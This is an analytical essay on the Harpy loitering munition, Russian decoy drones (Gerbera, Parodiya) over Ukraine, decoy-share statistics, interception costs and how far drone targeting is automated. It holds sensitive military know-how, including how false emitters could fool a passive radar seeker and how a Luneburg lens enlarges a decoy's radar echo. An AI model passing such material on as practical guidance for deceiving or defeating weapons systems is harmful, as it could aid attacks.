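Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to search a district for the radars of a particular missile system. The planners have checked the district and found no such radar near a hospital or school. An hour after launch, a truck-mounted radar stops next to a village clinic and begins to transmit. Its signal matches the type the Harpy is searching for, so the Harpy dives at the radar.

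The Harpy has found a radar, which is what its commander sent it to find. The radar is a lawful target, so the duty of distinction causes little difficulty, and the Harpy's defenders have the better case on this point.

Proportionality is harder to judge, because it depends on what is near the radar. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour over open ground could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres after an hour, so the planners could judge only the district as a whole. Suppose they thought there was a 2 per cent chance that a radar would switch on close to civilians. If the launch counts as the attack, the commander may reasonably have accepted that risk of serious civilian harm in return for destroying a radar. But if the dive counts as the attack, proportionality has to be judged for this particular radar, which is one of the few near civilians, and nobody has weighed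 the harm to the patients in the clinic against the radar's value.

The objection is that nobody had the chance to weigh them and decide whether to attack. A person might still have attacked, perhaps because the radar was guiding missiles at an aircraft at that moment, or might have waited for the truck to move on.

Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. On his reading, the commander's earlier checks count, but part of the duty remains after launch. The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem, because nobody could recall the Harpy even if a drone overhead filmed the clinic in time.

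A pilot firing a HARM would have known which radar was the target and could have checked its position on a map. The pilot might still have overlooked the clinic, and could not have recalled the missile either, but little on the ground changes in four and a half minutes. A Harop operator might have seen the clinic through the camera and aborted the dive, if the link was working and the picture was clear.

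Better planning would make the Harpy safer. The commander could shorten the search, choose a smaller district or, if the software can store them, mark no-dive zones around every known clinic. Over the sea or an empty desert, these limits might leave very little to verify later. But they would not protect a clinic that opened that morning or one missing from the map. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that many loitering munitions need an operator's approval before they strike, and connects this to the large number of civilians and civilian objects on land.

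The argument for choosing targets by class therefore holds where planners can be confident about everything in the search area for as long as the weapon can fly, which is up to nine hours. In a populated district, they can seldom be that confident for even an hour.

### False emitters

A defender could also deceive a Harpy with a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. This is an inference from how the weapon works, as no documented case seems to be public. The general contest between seekers and devices that confuse them is well established. Scharre and Horowitz describe a constant race between armed forces that build such devices and those that improve seekers to resist them.

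A passive seeker detects only the signal, so if an imitation meets the stored criteria, the weapon has no basis for rejecting it. The missile crews in Lebanon and Iraq could question whether an apparent aircraft was real and decide how likely that had to be before they fired. Nothing in IAI's descriptions suggests that the Harpy estimates how likely it is that a signal comes from a real radar.

The defender also has an advantage in timing. Suppose the real radar transmits for one minute in every hour and the false one transmits all the time. A Harpy that arrives at a random moment has a 59 in 60 chance of finding only the false one transmitting. An experienced officer might be suspicious of the continuous signal, because a crew that wants to survive would not transmit all the time. Engineers could program the Harpy to reject continuous signals, but once the defender guessed this rule, it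 could switch the false radar on and off too.

A second kind of sensor would help more. A Harop operator might see through the camera that the transmitter is a small antenna on a trailer, with no launchers or crew around it. Palladyne's planned data sharing might let one drone's camera check what another drone's seeker has detected, although it could also spread a false detection to the whole group. But a defender willing to spend more could surround the transmitter with dummy vehicles, like the imitation Patriot batteries in Ukraine.

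The Harpy would dive on a false radar just as it would on a real one. Usually the attacker would lose only an expensive weapon, but civilians would be in danger if the false radar stood near them. A defender who deliberately put one beside a clinic, either to shield the false radar from attack or to have the clinic hit, would be violating the law of war, but the attacker would still have its own duties to the patients.

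## Russia's decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia launched about 2,000 decoys at Ukraine in December 2025 alone, whereas the coalition planned 38 Chukar flights to Baghdad in 1991. The decoys over Lebanon and Iraq flew ahead of crewed aircraft, while Russia's fly among armed drones that look much the same on radar. Russia's decoys also come nearly every night, so a Ukrainian crew that fires at one may need the same ammunition again within hours.

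Most of the armed drones have been Shahed-136s, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. The two main decoys are the Gerbera and the Parodiya (Russian for "parody").

### The Gerbera and the Parodiya

Russia assembles the Gerbera from plywood and foam at a factory in Yelabuga, Tatarstan, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Romanenko, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence unveils "unboxing" of Russian Gerbera drone*, 2024). The munitions database OSMP lists it with a small petrol engine and a reported range of 600 kilometres. The Parodiya is much smaller than a Shahed and has no warhead, according to the same intelligence agency (Ukrainska Pravda, *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details*, 2024). The news site Ukranews rated the Parodiya better made than the Gerbera, and noted the Gerbera's hot-melt glue and self-tapping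 screws.

A person familiar with Russian drone production told the Associated Press that Russia drew up a plan in late 2022, codenamed Operation False Target, to launch armed drones together with dozens of decoys. In early 2023 Russia tied radar reflectors to balloons, apparently without much success, according to Covert Shores' *Ukraine Decoy UAV*. Ukrinform's summary of the AP investigation, *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*, dates the first Gerbera and Parodiya drones to August 2024.

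Russia was using similar drones slightly earlier. In July 2024 a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman told Reuters that Russia had used two new types of foam and plywood drone in five attacks within two or three weeks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's intel tells of Russia's drones used to locate air defenses*. These may have been early Gerberas and Parodiyas.

Reports differ widely on how much cheaper a Gerbera is than a Shahed. Romanenko quotes the intelligence agency as saying it is "tens of times cheaper", while Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV* gives the same finding as ten times cheaper. A later article, *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* (2026), puts a Gerbera at about $10,000 and a Geran-2 at $35,000 to $80,000, which makes the decoy about four to eight times cheaper. For the Parodiya, Kyiv Post cites an estimate of no more than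 $200 for all the electronics, excluding the airframe and engine.

### How a small drone returns a large echo

Foam and plywood reflect radar poorly, so a bare decoy would look smaller than a Shahed. The Parodiya makes up for this with a Luneburg lens, a ball that bends radio waves most strongly at its centre and less towards its surface. Waves that arrive from one direction therefore meet at a single spot on the far side. Foil covers part of the surface, and waves that meet there bounce back through the ball towards the radar.

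Unlike a flat metal plate, the lens works over a wide range of angles, so the echo stays strong as the drone turns. It takes radar energy that would otherwise have scattered or passed by and sends it back towards the radar, without adding any of its own.

The lens is much simpler than the altered radar pulses of the American MALD. It enlarges the drone's radar echo but imitates nothing else about a Shahed. That can be enough to deceive Ukrainian crews, who often have little other information. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, told the Associated Press that a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. He added that his forces cannot identify the exact target in flight, so they must jam it or shoot at it.

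Ihnat's description shows that the decoy has to copy very little. An air defence system that identifies targets by trajectory and velocity cannot distinguish a Shahed from a foam drone flying the same route at the same speed. The size of the echo was one of the few remaining clues, and the lens removes it.

### Cameras, warheads and dummy missiles

Some decoys also carry out reconnaissance. One of the two types that Ukraine noticed in July 2024 carried a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card, and sent pictures back over the mobile phone network. The intelligence spokesman said that Russia was using it to find the mobile groups that shoot at drones with machine guns. Romanenko adds that Gerberas record the strikes of other drones. Such a drone may therefore reveal a crew's position even if the crew correctly dismisses it as a decoy.

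Some decoys also carry explosives. OSMP reports Gerbera variants with warheads of a few kilograms, and Militarnyi describes versions that an operator can steer onto a target using a camera. In July 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) described another small drone, shaped like a Shahed, that Russia used for reconnaissance and deception. It could carry up to 15 kilograms, compared with the usual 50 or so for a Shahed. A Gerbera that lands in a field may therefore be armed, even though the type usually serves as a decoy.

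Russia has also begun to spend more on these aircraft. *Russia Putting Anti-Jam Antennas on Foam Decoys for Shaheds* describes a foam Gerbera with a 12-element antenna, which generally resists jamming better than the older four- and eight-element types. A year earlier, such antennas had been too scarce even for Russia's glide bombs. One likely reason for the change is that a decoy draws no fire if jamming brings it down early. The antenna would also help if the Gerbera were meant to scout or strike.

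Russia also uses fake missiles to deceive Ukrainian defenders at close range. Late in 2025, observers spotted the first Shahed carrying an R-60, an air-to-air missile that threatens the aircraft Ukraine sends to hunt drones. Russia then began fitting mock-ups of it, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said the mock-ups were meant to frighten Ukrainian aircrews and draw interceptor units towards the drone, since every unit would want to destroy such an important target. In Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»* (2026), Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, who studies captured Russian weapons, confirmed that Geran-2s had carried real and fake R-60s, as well as a shoulder-launched missile.

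The drone in this case is a real weapon, and only its missile may be fake. A closer look usually helps Ukrainian crews tell a decoy from an armed drone, but here it can mislead them because they may see a mock-up missile. A pilot who sees a missile under the wing must either keep away or attack from a safer direction, and both take time. Beskrestnov said Ukraine needed to find a way to tell the fake missiles from real ones, but did not suggest one.

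### Ukraine's own decoys

Ukraine also uses decoy drones against Russia. Covert Shores describes a Ukrainian drone with a small electric motor and a radar reflector but no warhead, though it may carry a self-destruct charge. A Ukrainian company has since unveiled the Spectr, which UNITED24 Media calls a "smart" decoy for confusing radars.

Nobody outside Ukraine's forces can say how common Ukraine's decoy drones are. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, an independent tally by Owl Insight (2026), lists 15,848 Ukrainian drones that the Russian defence ministry reported destroying in November 2026. Russia publishes only the number it claims to have shot down, not the number launched, and any decoys its crews destroyed would count in that total. If Ukraine sends many decoys, a large Russian figure may partly reflect how well they work.

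### Who counts the decoys

In October 2024 Russia launched more than 2,000 drones, and Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that about half were decoys. Beskrestnov and the person who told the Associated Press about Operation False Target both put the share at more than half. The estimates came from people who had seen a good deal of wreckage, but their method is not public.

The figures became more regular on 8 September 2025, when Ukrainian official sources began to publish the approximate number of strike drones in each attack. Igor Anokhin of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, compiles them. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, calculated that strike drones made up 59 per cent of launches in 2025 and decoys the other 41 per cent. There was no official split for January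 to August, and his estimates of the strike share for those months are all 59 per cent, the same as the average for the last four months of the year. He appears to have applied that average to the earlier months, which weakens the annual figure and means his table cannot show whether the share fell between late 2024 and September 2025.

The analyst Marcus Welsch also keeps a regular count, in a monthly monitor published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, with the organisation Kyiv Dialogue. His *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XII* uses Air Force reports, as Anokhin does, so any agreement between the two mostly reflects their shared source. Ihnat gave roughly the same picture on television in October 2025, putting the mix at 60 per cent strike drones and 40 per cent decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

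Later issues of the monitor cover February 2026, in Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026), and March, in a report from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The most recent figures that explicitly separate decoys from other drones are for April, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026).

| Month | Drones launched | Decoys | Source |
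|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Over 2,000 | About 50% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | About 37% | Kyiv Dialogue |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 37% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |

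The share seems to have fallen slightly as the number of drones rose, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a trend when the nightly figures are approximate. The official counts of strike drones on three December nights were 300, 270 and 400, round numbers that look like estimates. Crews cannot examine a drone that jamming sent into a river, and if Ihnat is right about the radar, nobody could have classified it in the air.

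The mix of drones in individual attacks can also differ from the monthly average. Anokhin found that strike drones can make up as much as 80 per cent of a small, targeted attack, and that their share is usually lower in mass attacks.

### December 2025 worked through

Anokhin and Welsch both count 5,131 drones launched in December 2025. Anokhin lists 3,065 as strike drones, which leaves 2,066 decoys, or 40 per cent. Welsch gives 38 per cent, or about 1,950. The difference is small enough to come from rounding.

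Welsch and Anokhin differ more on the outcomes. Welsch reports that Ukraine failed to intercept 987 drones, while Anokhin counts 886 "hits". The counts probably differ because a drone can escape the defences and still hit nothing. Welsch notes that 130 of the drones and missiles that got through in December missed their targets. Anokhin's table counts every drone that did not hit as an interception, so drones that simply crashed raise the interception figure.

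How many of the 987 were armed? If armed drones and decoys got through at equal rates, the answer is

987 × 3,065 / 5,131 ≈ 590

Nobody has shown that the rates were equal, however. Let *k* be a decoy's chance of getting through divided by an armed drone's chance. Then the number of armed drones that got through is

987 × 3,065 / (3,065 + 2,066*k*)

| Assumption | *k* | Armed drones through | Share of all armed drones |
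|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy got through | 0 | 987 | 32% |
| Decoys half as likely to get through | 0.5 | 738 | 24% |
| Equal chances | 1 | 590 | 19% |
| Decoys twice as likely to get through | 2 | 420 | 14% |

Even within this range of assumptions, the official interception rate of 81 per cent for the month is therefore compatible with Ukraine stopping anything from 68 to 86 per cent of the armed drones. Anokhin measures effectiveness by dividing all hits by the number of strike drones alone, which gives 29 per cent. This assumes that strike drones caused every hit, which is reasonable if "hit" means visible damage, but some Gerberas carry warheads.

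The value of *k* probably differs from one. Crews short of ammunition may let a drone pass once they have seen or heard that it is a decoy, which would raise *k*. A cheap decoy with a simple antenna may be easier to jam, which would lower it. The new antennas on some Gerberas would change *k* again.

The hit rate also depends on the mix of attacks. In December the largest raids were among the least effective. On the night of 5 to 6 December Russia launched 653 drones, including about 300 strike drones, and 60 of the 653 hit. On 11 December, 45 per cent of all drones hit. Anokhin attributes such differences partly to distance, because drones attacking cities near the front or the border spend less time over Ukrainian territory.

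Suppose a month had only two attacks. In one, Russia sends 600 drones, half of them armed, and 5 per cent get through. In the other it sends 100, of which 80 are armed, and 40 per cent get through. Within each attack, armed drones and decoys have the same chance of getting through. Of the 70 drones that get through, 47 are armed. An analyst with only the monthly totals would estimate 38, because 380 of the 700 drones sent were armed. Averaging over the month makes the armed drones look less successful than they were, so if December followed this pattern, the estimate of 590 is too low.

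### Jet-powered drones

Since the summer of 2026, Russia has relied much more on jet-powered drones. The Geran-3 is a jet-powered relative of the Geran-2 that can reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than twice the older drone's speed according to Welsch. Zaruba dates its first use to January 2024, but Welsch found only isolated cases in 2025, when Russia could not yet make enough engines. The Geran-4 and Geran-5, which are faster or redesigned versions, followed.

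*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June 2026 to 1,500 in July, and argues that Ukraine's leaders failed to foresee the change. Ihnat said that by August these drones made up as much as two-thirds of some attacks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). In mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). That was probably too high, since Russia launched 1,126 in the week of 22 to 28 November, a pace of about 4,800 a month.

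Ukraine finds these drones harder to stop. In October 2026 it intercepted 66 per cent of jets and 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The same announcement gives 6,473 drones launched and 4,859 destroyed, an overall rate of 75 per cent. The share of jets, *x*, follows from

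0.66*x* + 0.89(1 − *x*) = 0.75

which gives about 61 per cent. This holds only if the two rates cover everything in the total. The announcement lists types of Shahed and does not say whether decoys are included, so the 75 per cent may not be comparable with the 81 per cent of December 2025.

In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and neutralised 91 per cent of its other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jet-powered Shaheds and roughly 70 other drones got through. *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) shows that the second category combines conventional Shaheds with Gerberas and Parodiyas. The most recent official statistics therefore sort drones by engine and no longer show the share of decoys.

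These figures still limit the possible share of decoys. Russia launched about 1,900 drones that week, and 59 per cent of them were jets. Unless Russia has jet-powered decoys that nobody has reported, at most 41 per cent were decoys. On some days the limit is far lower. Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026) reported Ihnat as saying on 20 November that jets sometimes make up 95 per cent of a day's drones, which would leave at most 5 per cent for decoys, while on other days up to 90 per cent are classic Shaheds.

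A jet drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour is very probably armed, because a Gerbera with a small petrol engine cannot reach that speed. But a crew has less time to respond to it, because the jet covers 50 kilometres in five minutes and a Geran-2 needs more than ten. Slower contacts may at the same time become less likely to be armed. If decoys still made up a third of all launches in that November week, they would have been about four in five of the drones without jet engines. No official has published that share, and the real one may be much lower.

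### What each side pays

The usual argument for cheap drones is that they cost less than the missiles used to shoot them down. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and an interceptor missile at several hundred thousand dollars. Decoys, which are cheaper still, widen the gap. A hypothetical attack with 60 Geran-2s at $35,000 each and 40 Gerbera decoys at $10,000 each would cost Russia $2.5 million. If Ukraine fired one $400,000 missile at each drone, it would spend $40 million, or 16 times as much. For the decoys alone, the ratio would be 40 to 1.

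Where it can, Ukraine counters drones with jamming, machine guns and, increasingly, cheap interceptor drones instead of missiles. CSIS judges that Ukraine has kept the cost exchange favourable, although it has run down its stock of expensive Western missiles. Ukranews also reported that the Parodiya decoy was much less effective than Moscow could have hoped. Ukrainian media have an interest in saying so, but the report fits the evidence that Ukraine counters many decoys with something cheaper than a missile.

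A commander deciding whether to fire should compare the price of the missile with the damage the drone would do, not with the price of the drone. Firing makes sense when *p*, the probability that the contact is armed, exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost of the interceptor divided by the damage an armed drone would do. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a contact is armed, a $400,000 missile is worth firing when that damage would be more than about $670,000. A hit on a large transformer or an apartment building could easily do more damage than that. With a $4,000 interceptor, the threshold falls to less than $7,000, and the crew would hardly need to know whether the drone was a decoy.

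This reply assumes that Ukraine can buy another missile. Welsch reports that interceptor supply became a serious problem from March 2025, because American policy fluctuated and factories could make only a limited number of missiles for the Patriot, Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles. In December 2025 Ukraine stopped only about a quarter of the ballistic missiles. A missile fired at a drone may thus be missing when a ballistic missile arrives, and the loss to Ukraine is then the damage it could have prevented. Anokhin similarly thinks that the more important purpose of the raids of more than 400 drones, which usually accompany missiles, is to exhaust the defences so that the missiles get through.

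If that is right, the number of drones that hit something understates their value to Russia. The difference is hard to estimate because nobody can tell which missiles an interceptor would have stopped if it had not been used on a drone.

Decoys may now save Russia less money than they used to. Russia paid about $200,000 for each imported Shahed but can build a Geran-2 for $35,000, according to estimates collected in *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025). At today's prices, 20 Gerbera decoys cost as much as one imported Shahed did, but a Geran-2 costs only as much as three or four. The armed drone distracts the defenders just as well and can also destroy a power station. This would be a reason for the share of decoys to fall, though Russia has given no explanation.

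### Are these drones autonomous weapons?

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons. A Geran-2 usually flies a preset route to coordinates that someone entered before launch. It needs no help after takeoff, but a person has already chosen the building it will hit. In this respect it resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile, and a raid of 600 is comparable to a mass missile launch. The Harpy has more freedom because its user specifies only a class of target and an area. An unarmed Parodiya fits the definition of an autonomous weapon even less than the Geran-2 does, because it doesn't apply force to a target.

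Some newer Geran-2s have cameras and radio modems that let an operator steer them in flight. Welsch reports that in October 2025 Russia used drones with night-vision cameras and radio control against moving trains, which a drone on a preset route could hardly hit. He puts the guided drones' range at about 200 kilometres, probably with relays on the ground. If the operator picks the train, a person is approving the attack. Anokhin suggests that the need for trained operators may be one reason the number of launches stopped growing in late 2025.

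That shortage is also a reason to replace the operator with software, as is jamming. A drone that Ukrainian investigators examined in June 2025 carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can process video on board. Welsch says it enables "autonomous target acquisition". Zaruba also lists artificial intelligence among the changes to the Geran-2.

Such a computer can do several jobs. It can guide the drone by comparing the ground below with stored pictures when jamming blocks satellite navigation. It can keep the drone pointed at a transformer that a person chose from a photograph. It can also search an area for anything that looks like a transformer and direct the drone to attack what it finds. The drone selects a target without further human intervention only in the last case, though the hardware may be identical in all three.

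Published reports often do not separate these uses. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. This is serious evidence that Russia has the capability, but it leaves open whether the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets or only navigated there autonomously. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts believe Russia's recent daytime attacks with jets are meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later use. This is plausible because cameras capture more detail in daylight.

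If Russia does let drones choose targets over a city, the case for control by class is much weaker than it was for the Harpy, which attacks radars. Recognition software has to distinguish an electrical substation from the roof of a school in moving video. Even a correct identification would not establish whether the substation was a lawful target or how many people lived beside it.

An autonomous drone looks the same as any other on a Ukrainian crew's screen, but jamming is less likely to stop it. Jamming the radio link can cut a drone off from its operator, and jamming satellite signals can send one on a preset route off course. Neither has much effect on a drone that steers by its own camera, so the crew has to shoot it down.

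## How Ukraine sorts and intercepts mixed attacks

Ukraine shoots down most Russian drones with cheap weapons and tries to save its missiles for targets that few other weapons can stop. Crews that have a cheap interceptor for every incoming object can also skip much of the work of telling decoys from armed drones. Software now guides some of these interceptors for most of their flight, but a person still picks the target in the systems that Ukraine has described publicly.

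### Guns, aircraft, missiles and interceptor drones

Radar detects drones at long range, but hills and the curve of the Earth hide those that fly low, so Ukraine also listens for their engines. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in a US Army journal, describes listening boxes that each contain an ordinary Android phone, cost just over $500 and sit on mobile phone masts. The Sky Fortress network has 14,000 such sensors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*. Janes (2023) reported that the network feeds its detections into Virazh, Ukraine's command network for air defence.

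Davis writes that the software at first recognised hostile targets only half the time, but gave no false alarms after more training. When Russia altered the sound of its munitions, accuracy fell by 3 per cent until the developers retrained the software. The false-alarm figure probably describes performance in a test rather than every night in the field. It also does not count missed drones, and detecting a decoy with a noisy petrol engine would count as correct.

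Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, studied the weapons behind these sensors in summer 2026. According to RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), the first line of defence is deep belts of mobile teams with machine guns, larger anti-aircraft guns, shoulder-launched missiles and many thousands of interceptor drones. Each team covers so little ground that a given drone is unlikely to come within its range. But there are so many teams, one behind another, that these short-range defences now account for most of the Gerans and Gerberas that Ukraine shoots down. If a drone had to pass 15 teams and each had a one-in-ten chance of stopping it, it would get past them all about 21 per cent of the time. The weapons are cheap, but the belts need a lot of people.

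Bronk is more doubtful about using fighters. Ukraine's F-16s have destroyed well over 2,500 Gerans and Gerberas, but have used up missiles and flying hours at an unsustainable rate. Pilots now use cannon and cheaper rockets where they can. They must fly fast and close to a small, slow target, and fragments from an exploding Geran can hit the aircraft, Bronk told Breaking Defense (*How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively*, 2026). He considers helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns much more efficient. But Ukraine has too few helicopters to cover approach corridors 60 to 70 kilometres wide, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty that Euromaidan Press reported in May 2025.

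Bronk describes the NASAMS and IRIS-T missile systems as highly effective against cruise missiles. Only Patriot and the European SAMP/T can reliably stop ballistic missiles. Patriot interceptors have become scarcer worldwide because the United States and the Gulf states fired so many at Iranian missiles and drones.

Jamming uses no ammunition. Official figures for the night of 6 to 7 May 2025, also reported by Euromaidan Press, list 187 drones. Ukraine shot down 81 Shahed-type drones, and 64 decoys disappeared from radar without causing damage. Since radar cannot distinguish decoys from armed drones, the air force may have counted drones as decoys simply because they vanished harmlessly. Jamming has also become harder. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that most Shaheds now carry antennas with at least 12 elements.

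Use of interceptor drones has grown fastest. They chase a drone and ram it or explode beside it. A typical one, the Sting, costs around $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). The air force colonel in charge of interceptors said their share of the drones destroyed was 30 per cent by the end of winter, according to Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026). Officials also reported that interceptors destroyed 33,000 drones in March 2026. Most of these must have been small battlefield drones, because Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range ones that month.

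Jet-powered drones have made this layer less effective. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, the overall interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent in June 2026 to 86.8 per cent in July, mainly because of faster drones. Mobile gun teams that had about a minute to react may now have as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). Ukraine has responded with faster interceptors, including the jet-powered Alexa Spatium, which entered service in August. In November a Ukrainian brigade said its ground robot had shot down a jet Shahed (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*).

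### What the software does and what the operator decides

Before anyone can choose a target, software has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025), the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said "everything is red" on the Virazh network's display during a raid, with drones coming from different directions. The picture can also be wrong. In *Russia shifts to massive waves of drone strikes*, an air defence commander told the Kharkiv outlet Gwara Media that radars may show three or four drones as one. Badly merged tracks can thus hide an armed drone beside a decoy, even if nobody has misclassified either.

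People in a control centre use the combined picture to send mobile teams to places where drones are likely to pass. Davis writes that the teams follow the radar picture on commercial tablets, then search the sky with spotlights and thermal sights. The teams complete the identification themselves if there is time.

MaXon Systems, a Ukrainian company, makes the most automated interceptor that Ukraine has publicly described. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that 95 per cent of the interception is automated, from launch to destruction. The remaining steps include the decision to attack, which the operator makes by watching the tracks, selecting one and ordering the engagement. The software then flies the interceptor to the area "without manual piloting", as UNITED24 Media puts it, finds the enemy drone and steers into it. Ukraine has used the system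 successfully in combat in the Kharkiv region.

The ministry calls this autonomous, although a person selects each target, with one possible exception. If the radar has merged several drones into a single track, the operator selects the track and the software may decide which drone to hit. This hardly matters for a group of Shaheds and Gerberas, but the software could hit a Ukrainian helicopter if the radar had merged one into the track.

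A member of a Ukrainian interception unit told Molloy that all manufacturers were working towards fully autonomous interceptors but "they are not there yet". Molloy also judges that AI guidance for the last part of a drone's flight is still immature and unreliable at scale. The ministry's report of success is consistent with this, because a system can work in one region without being reliable enough for thousands of crews.

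People also decide what lessons to draw from each raid. In Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that after every major attack Ukrainian forces examined which routes the drones took, where they were intercepted, and how well guns, jammers and interceptor drones had worked.

### Sorting a hundred drones

Suppose Russia sends 100 drones, of which 60 are armed and 40 are decoys. A classifier flags a drone as armed if its radar echo, sound and path look suspicious enough. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the armed drones, but also 30 per cent of the decoys. (The figures are invented.)

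| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Armed drones | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Decoys | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All drones | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If the defenders fire one interceptor at each flagged drone, they use 66 instead of 100. Of the 34 they keep, 28 would have gone to decoys. The other six would have gone to armed drones that now pass unengaged.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends again on the cost of an interceptor, *C*, and the damage that an armed drone would do, *L*. Six of the 34 unflagged drones are armed, so if every interceptor hits and decoys do no damage, the defenders should fire at all 34 when

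34*C* < 6*L*, or *L* > 5.7*C*

Firing a $2,300 interceptor drone at an unflagged contact is worthwhile if an armed drone would do more than about $13,000 of damage. For a $400,000 missile, the threshold is about $2.3 million. Both thresholds double if the interceptors hit only half the time. A crew protecting a large transformer would probably fire interceptor drones at everything, but might let the unflagged contacts go if it had only missiles.

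Guns can be expensive too. Texty reported that gunners sometimes fired 30 to 40 programmable shells, each costing around $9,000, at one drone without hitting it. That comes to between $270,000 and $360,000, nearly the price of the missile in the example.

The decision to shoot also depends on what is below the drone. Over open country, a team can leave an unflagged drone to the next team, which may get a better look. Near a power station or an apartment block, there may be no next team, but shooting the drone down can drop wreckage on people. If falling wreckage did $20,000 of damage on average, the threshold for using the cheap interceptor would rise from $13,000 to about $126,000. No commander can put a sensible price on the people below, but commanders still have to compare the drone's likely victims with those of the wreckage.

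The classifier is valuable mainly to a defender with too few interceptors to fire at everything. With 66 interceptors, the defenders would engage an average of about 40 armed drones without the classifier and 54 with it. With 100 interceptors, they could engage all 60 armed drones without it. Ukraine has this kind of shortage with Patriot missiles, but much less so with interceptor drones, at least against slow drones.

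Crews who have enough ammunition therefore have good reason to shoot at every drone. Another reason is that some decoys carry explosives. Crews also often lack a classifier as good as the one in the example. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, a Ukrainian gunner said of a drone's type that "we only find out after it's shot down."

### Do decoys push defenders towards automatic fire?

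Decoys give defenders more to do. If crews fire at everything, a raid with 60 armed drones and 40 decoys requires two-thirds more engagements than the 60 armed drones alone. But Russia could have bought more armed drones instead, so it is fairer to compare raids of the same price. At $10,000 for a Gerbera decoy and $35,000 for an armed Geran-2, the money for 40 decoys would buy about 11 armed drones. The defenders would then face about 71 drones instead of 100.

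Each of those extra contacts may need an operator, and Ukraine is short of people. *Ukraine developing software for automatic interception of Shahed drones by FPV UAVs* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) reports that the developer of another program, Sky Hunter, wanted to minimise human involvement in interceptions. The defence ministry says that autonomy allows a faster response to mass attacks. Ukraine announced the MaXon system's combat success in May 2026, before Russia's launches of jet-powered drones rose sharply in July, which supports the view that the number of drones was driving automation before their speed was.

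The officers and engineers who now call most clearly for automation are worried about speed. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, argues in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that command systems must classify targets automatically because a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a jet. The known decoys are much slower, so they are not the reason there is less time for these decisions.

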